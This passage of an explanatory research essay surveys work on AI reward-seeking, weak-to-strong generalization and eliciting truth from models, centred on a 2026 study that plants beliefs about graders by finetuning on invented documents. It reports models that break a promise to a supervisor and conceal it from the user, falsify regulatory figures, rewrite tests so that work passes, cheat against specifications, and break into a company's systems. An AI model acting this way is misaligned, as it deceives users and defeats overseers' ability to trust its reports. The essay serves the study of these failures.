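The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes, and copied more as training went on. Theorem 5.1 would lead us to expect this increase, since training selects against honesty only as it approaches the best possible score. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging.

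These encouraging results may not extend to human graders. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will be very good at predicting human errors, whereas GPT-4 had no special experience of predicting a small model's errors. In early experiments, students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. The pretraining text also contained many correct human answers to similar questions, so the students may have been recalling those answers instead of going beyond them. One image experiment avoided this second problem by using an old classifier to supervise a newer model that had never seen a label. The student again became much more accurate than its supervisor.

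If a model leans towards honesty, the labelling dilemma becomes less severe, because developers would not need separating cases and could leave out every question on which the grader might be wrong. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable in the remaining labels, but a billion examples might require a rate near one in a billion. To reduce errors, they suggest penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to raise doubts about each label, and rechecking the few labels that influence the model most. The students in OpenAI's experiment tolerated far more errors than this on some tasks, probably because those errors were hard to predict.

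### From easy questions to hard ones

Training only on safe labels means training on easier questions than the ones that matter, so the model has to generalize to harder ones. Recent results are mixed. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on 802 simpler planning problems and found that every method except plain fine-tuning on examples improved performance on harder problems, with reinforcement learning helping most. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training on one level helped less the further the test questions were from that level.

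Both experiments measure whether a skill carries over to harder problems. A model could pass such tests and still give the grader's answer where the grader is wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, come closer to the question by adding something else that a method could find instead of the truth. They tested a range of methods for getting correct answers out of pretrained Llama models without any labels for the hard task. Some methods trained a probe on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels and looked for an internal direction along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Both the truth and the opinions of any reasonably consistent person have this property.

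In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model, and that a character's agreement is more salient than punctuation.

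A test on political statements had a similar result. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the answers from nearly every method matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Combining many probes and mixing labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones each helped in some tests, but neither was reliable.

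These results count against the idea that truth will be the most prominent concept in a pretrained model. They are weaker evidence about human approval in general, because none of the tests set the truth against a mistake most people make. When a character in the prompt agrees with a claim, that is only one opinion, and the political leaning used in other tests is not a belief about the facts in question. Canavan and colleagues also did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, including OpenAI's.

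*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that drawing a concept out of a pretrained model depends heavily on how prominent the concept is to that model. Its method searches for a set of labels that are consistent and easy for the model to predict from one another. It did no better than guessing when the hidden rule was to prefer poems that mention the sun, because nothing in the idea of a good poem suggests that rule. The paper also includes a task that pretrained models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled it with perfect consistency but were right on only 60% of the test examples. Graders can therefore agree with one another and still make mistakes that a model could learn.

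The most encouraging result in the 2026 tests came from a security task where methods had to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. When all or nearly all of the unlabelled examples were safe, the probe trained on easy statements about numbers ranked a malicious example above a safe one 87% of the time in a model with 70 billion parameters. No other method exceeded 75%. For the same probe in a model with 8 billion parameters, the figure was only 67%. Truth may be easier to find in larger models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

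Researchers could calculate these scores because they already knew which commands were malicious. A company might use such a probe to catch AIs breaking the law in ways that people would miss, but it could not check the probe's accuracy on those cases. If the probe's answers matched what people believed rather than what the AI had done, they would look right to every reviewer.

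## Models that pursue the grader's verdict

A model that pursues a favourable verdict from its grader also looks right to every reviewer, as long as the grader rewards what the developers wanted. Developers usually can't distinguish it from a model that shares their aim until the grader makes a mistake. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a method that works without such a mistake. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they changed what a model believed its grader wanted and measured whether its behaviour changed too.

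### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Højmark and colleagues consider a model more reward-seeking the more its beliefs about its grader guide its behaviour. Their term "grader" also covers a test after training or a monitor that watches a model in use. A model can score highly without being reward-seeking, as the boat-racing agent did with no concept of a grader.

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by doing something the developers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses an example to distinguish it from reward-seeking. A model notices that it could pass a coding test by writing the expected answers into its program, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and its developers see only an honest solution. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the July study, expects such a model to misbehave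 once it predicts that the grader is absent or easy to fool.

A model may pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping further training from changing its aims. The definition covers both cases because they look alike while a grader is present. Reward-seeking can depend on the setting. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but hardly ever in ordinary conversation, so each measurement applies only to the kind of task the researchers used.

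### Why the beliefs are not in the prompt

The simplest experiment would state the grader's preference in the prompt. The team's accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes one. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

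A test like this can expose a reward-seeking model, but a model that passes may still be seeking reward. Some models recognized the setup as a test, and one reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so it gave the same answer a loyal model would have given. A model may also disbelieve what it reads in a prompt, especially an odd claim such as that OpenAI's leadership has a rule about quotation marks. A model's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, because the model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

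Højmark and colleagues therefore finetuned the model on thousands of invented articles, transcripts and manuals written as if a false claim were true, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The model then carried this belief into a task whose prompt did not mention it. Earlier research had found that beliefs planted this way affect models' behavior on related tasks and persist under hostile questioning.

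In 2025, Anthropic trained models on documents in which Claude either never exploited its reward or often did. A model could respond to these simply by imitating the Claude they describe. The July study's documents describe only what graders and other parties prefer, not how a model acts on those preferences.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers picked coding choices that hardly matter, to keep the model's own values out of the comparison. One was whether to build a Python list with a comprehension, which is a single compact expression, or with a loop that adds items one at a time. The others were whether to use single or double quotation marks and which of two ways to handle errors.

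Planting one belief at a time did not reveal whom a model was trying to please. The researchers had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the company's leadership. When they gave it documents about an invented EU law that required comprehensions, the model reasoned that leadership would want to comply with the law, and it wrote comprehensions. Its style shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

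In the final method, the documents describe two parties who want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

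If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that served its users, and about zero for one that ignored both the users and the grader, however often it used comprehensions.

In the accounts example, no rewarded case could rule out the goal of filing whatever report earns the point. The contrastive method can expose even this goal by changing what the model expects to earn the point and then giving no points.

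A language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens, for each preference of each party. One document is a screencast script that claims graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise. In another, a speaker at a staff meeting quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the importance of double quotation marks. The researchers matched the two sides in length and tried to match them in tone.

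When they average over many tasks, they measure the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. A one-unit increase multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise a rate of 50% to 73% but a rate of 95% only to 98%.

The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. For example, when the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the gap for the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak, since the original model leaned towards the grader on all four sets and training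 moved it towards users on every one. If so, changes in the gap are easier to trust than its absolute size.

The reported rates come from one training run per setting. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of one another. But the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so fully independent runs would probably vary more.

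### The trend during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They came from a run in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make o3 more capable, without any safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of four parties and two directions. They gave these copies 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten involved a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but for this experiment the researchers scored only the code's style.

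The average gap rose in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoints when the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented EU law. It stayed flat or changed comparatively little for pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership. Højmark and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader.

The flat pairs are weaker evidence than they seem, because if later checkpoints responded more strongly to both users and leadership, the two effects could cancel out. Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge any existing lean towards the grader. The researchers separately examined this possibility, and whether longer reasoning gave later checkpoints more chances to recall the documents, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

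The rise also varied by task. It was clear on short programming tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma and on a set of programming exercises that the model worked through as an agent. The researchers don't know why, but suspect that models may recall the planted beliefs less often in some settings.

### A promise to a supervisor

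The researchers then replaced the style choices with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the test, a model needs a restricted tool to complete a coding assignment, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

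| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise, broke it and did not tell the user.

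The 9% is less reassuring than it looks. According to that copy's documents, leadership wanted the task finished, so by usually keeping its promise, the copy went against what it believed its developers wanted. Someone who saw only its behaviour would probably have called it honest.

The late checkpoint broke promises at almost the same rate before and after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The early copies broke promises much less often after reading either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made honesty more salient, regardless of who wanted it. The rates in the table are therefore poor estimates of how often the original checkpoints would lie. The gap between two copies of the same checkpoint is more informative, since both had read a great deal about honesty.

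A second test had a similar result. The model faced bad consequences unless it put false figures in a regulatory report. At the late checkpoint, its willingness to do this depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than it had at the early checkpoint.

### Models trained on rewards they could exploit

If the gap measures reward-seeking, it should be larger in models that have learned to exploit their rewards. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two such models by rewarding any solution that passed a set of tests. Both had learned to change the tests. Redwood did this training independently of the July study, whose documents did not mention the exploits.

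For comprehensions on short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that exploited tests. In Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that its version of gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more than its version of Kimi had, and the gaps fit that impression. Learning a single trick for passing tests would not explain why a model changed its coding style to suit the grader, so the larger gaps after training suggest that it also strengthened a more general tendency to please graders.

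### What broad pretraining did not prevent

All these models were first pretrained on broad data, which often describes people telling their examiners what they want to hear. Reinforcement learning still strengthened the proxy. Similarly, documents about well-behaved AIs had little lasting effect in OpenAI's midtraining experiment.

Pretraining may even make reward-seeking easier to learn. The contrastive method depends on the model having its own concept of a grader that matches the one in the documents. One reader of the study suggested that this concept comes from text about exams, software tests and the training of AI systems, and that reinforcement learning strengthens it wherever it helps earn reward. The study can't test this idea because it didn't vary the pretraining text or examine the models' internals. It also didn't measure o3 before reinforcement learning began, so it doesn't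 show how much of the early checkpoint's small gap came from pretraining.

More varied training tasks might not help much, because the labelling dilemma still applies. Højmark and colleagues add that training against bad behaviour may teach a reward-seeking model only what its graders reward in that setting.

Baum's incentive analysis gives a reason to expect this trend wherever breaking a rule increases reward. Training can then also favour motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies the rewarded action to itself, even though the reward never scores the reasoning directly. Baum argues that developers need a method under which more training makes a model safer.

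Some behaviour that looks like reward-seeking may come from uncertainty about which goal has priority. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding tasks in which the tests contradicted the written specification. Five usually cheated to satisfy the tests, in 88% of runs overall, and some justified this by calling the tests "the source of truth". The other two, both Claude models, followed the specification without further guidance. When the researchers added one sentence stating which goal had priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 runs, and in all but one run the model left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

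So the five models may have been unsure what the user wanted, unlike o3 in METR's tests, where telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. But the extra sentence could also have changed what the models expected a grader to reward. A reward-seeking model and a helpful one might respond to that sentence in the same way, so we would need a contrastive test to tell which kind these were.

### Would safety training change the result?

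The most important limit on the o3 results is that the checkpoints, unlike OpenAI's released models, had no safety training. One reader objected that such training might lead a model to put leadership's wishes above the grader's. This is possible, but gpt-oss-120b, a released model with safety training, already leaned towards the grader before Redwood changed it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers also gives grounds for caution, because it found that training against covert misbehaviour generalized less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

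The same reader pointed out that it is strange for OpenAI's leadership to care about a strict policy on quotation marks. A model might follow the grader partly because the leadership documents seem less believable. The grader's documents also present its preferences as a mark of good code, so a model might treat those preferences as expert advice. Either problem could widen the gap at any one checkpoint, but they explain its growth less well, since every checkpoint read the same documents. Treating the preferences as expert advice about code also can't explain the broken promises.

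The reader also questioned the transcripts, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked. In the study's tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at it in 39 to 42%. These tests used beliefs stated in the prompt, so they have the weaknesses already described, but they show that the quoted examples were not isolated cases.

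Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside another model, Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. However, Anthropic reports that the changes were mainly superficial, affecting style and presentation, with no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

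The o3 results come from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The study compared only four parties, so it would not have detected whether something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence a model more than the grader does. The researchers also altered the models before measuring them, by training them on documents meant to change their beliefs, and did not broadly check whether this training had changed anything else.

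Another reader asked whether the method works only because no company has yet trained its models to distrust planted documents. One of the researchers replied that training on false documents may stop working as models get better at noticing inconsistencies in what they have learned. He thought even current models could probably learn to recognize false beliefs instilled this way.

### A replication on an open model

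The strongest evidence against a general trend comes from *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), which repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

This result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a new model might show no effect either because it isn't reward-seeking or because the recipe doesn't suit it. Still, anyone can inspect the Olmo experiment, since vigji published the code, documents and outputs, but outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment without OpenAI's checkpoints.

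Reinforcement learning did make Olmo more likely to mention that it might be under evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that the model did so only about 1% of the time in pretraining. The rate rose when its developers fine-tuned it on example answers, collapsed when they trained it on preferences between answers, and rose again during reinforcement learning. If both results are right, a model can learn to notice evaluations without coming to side with the grader.

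Two days after the failed replication, Meinke wrote that models from different developers now tend to be reward-seeking. Meinke's main example is a cyberattack in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same attack prompted Baum's analysis. Training had surely not rewarded that specific attack, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. This is a plausible interpretation of one incident, but the contrastive results differ between models, with a large effect in gpt-oss-120b, a small one in Kimi K2.5 and none in Olmo 3.

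The differences could come from how much reinforcement learning each model had, what its training tasks rewarded or how well the documents suited it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. That method might show which parts of o3's training increased reward-seeking and whether Olmo's training lacked them.
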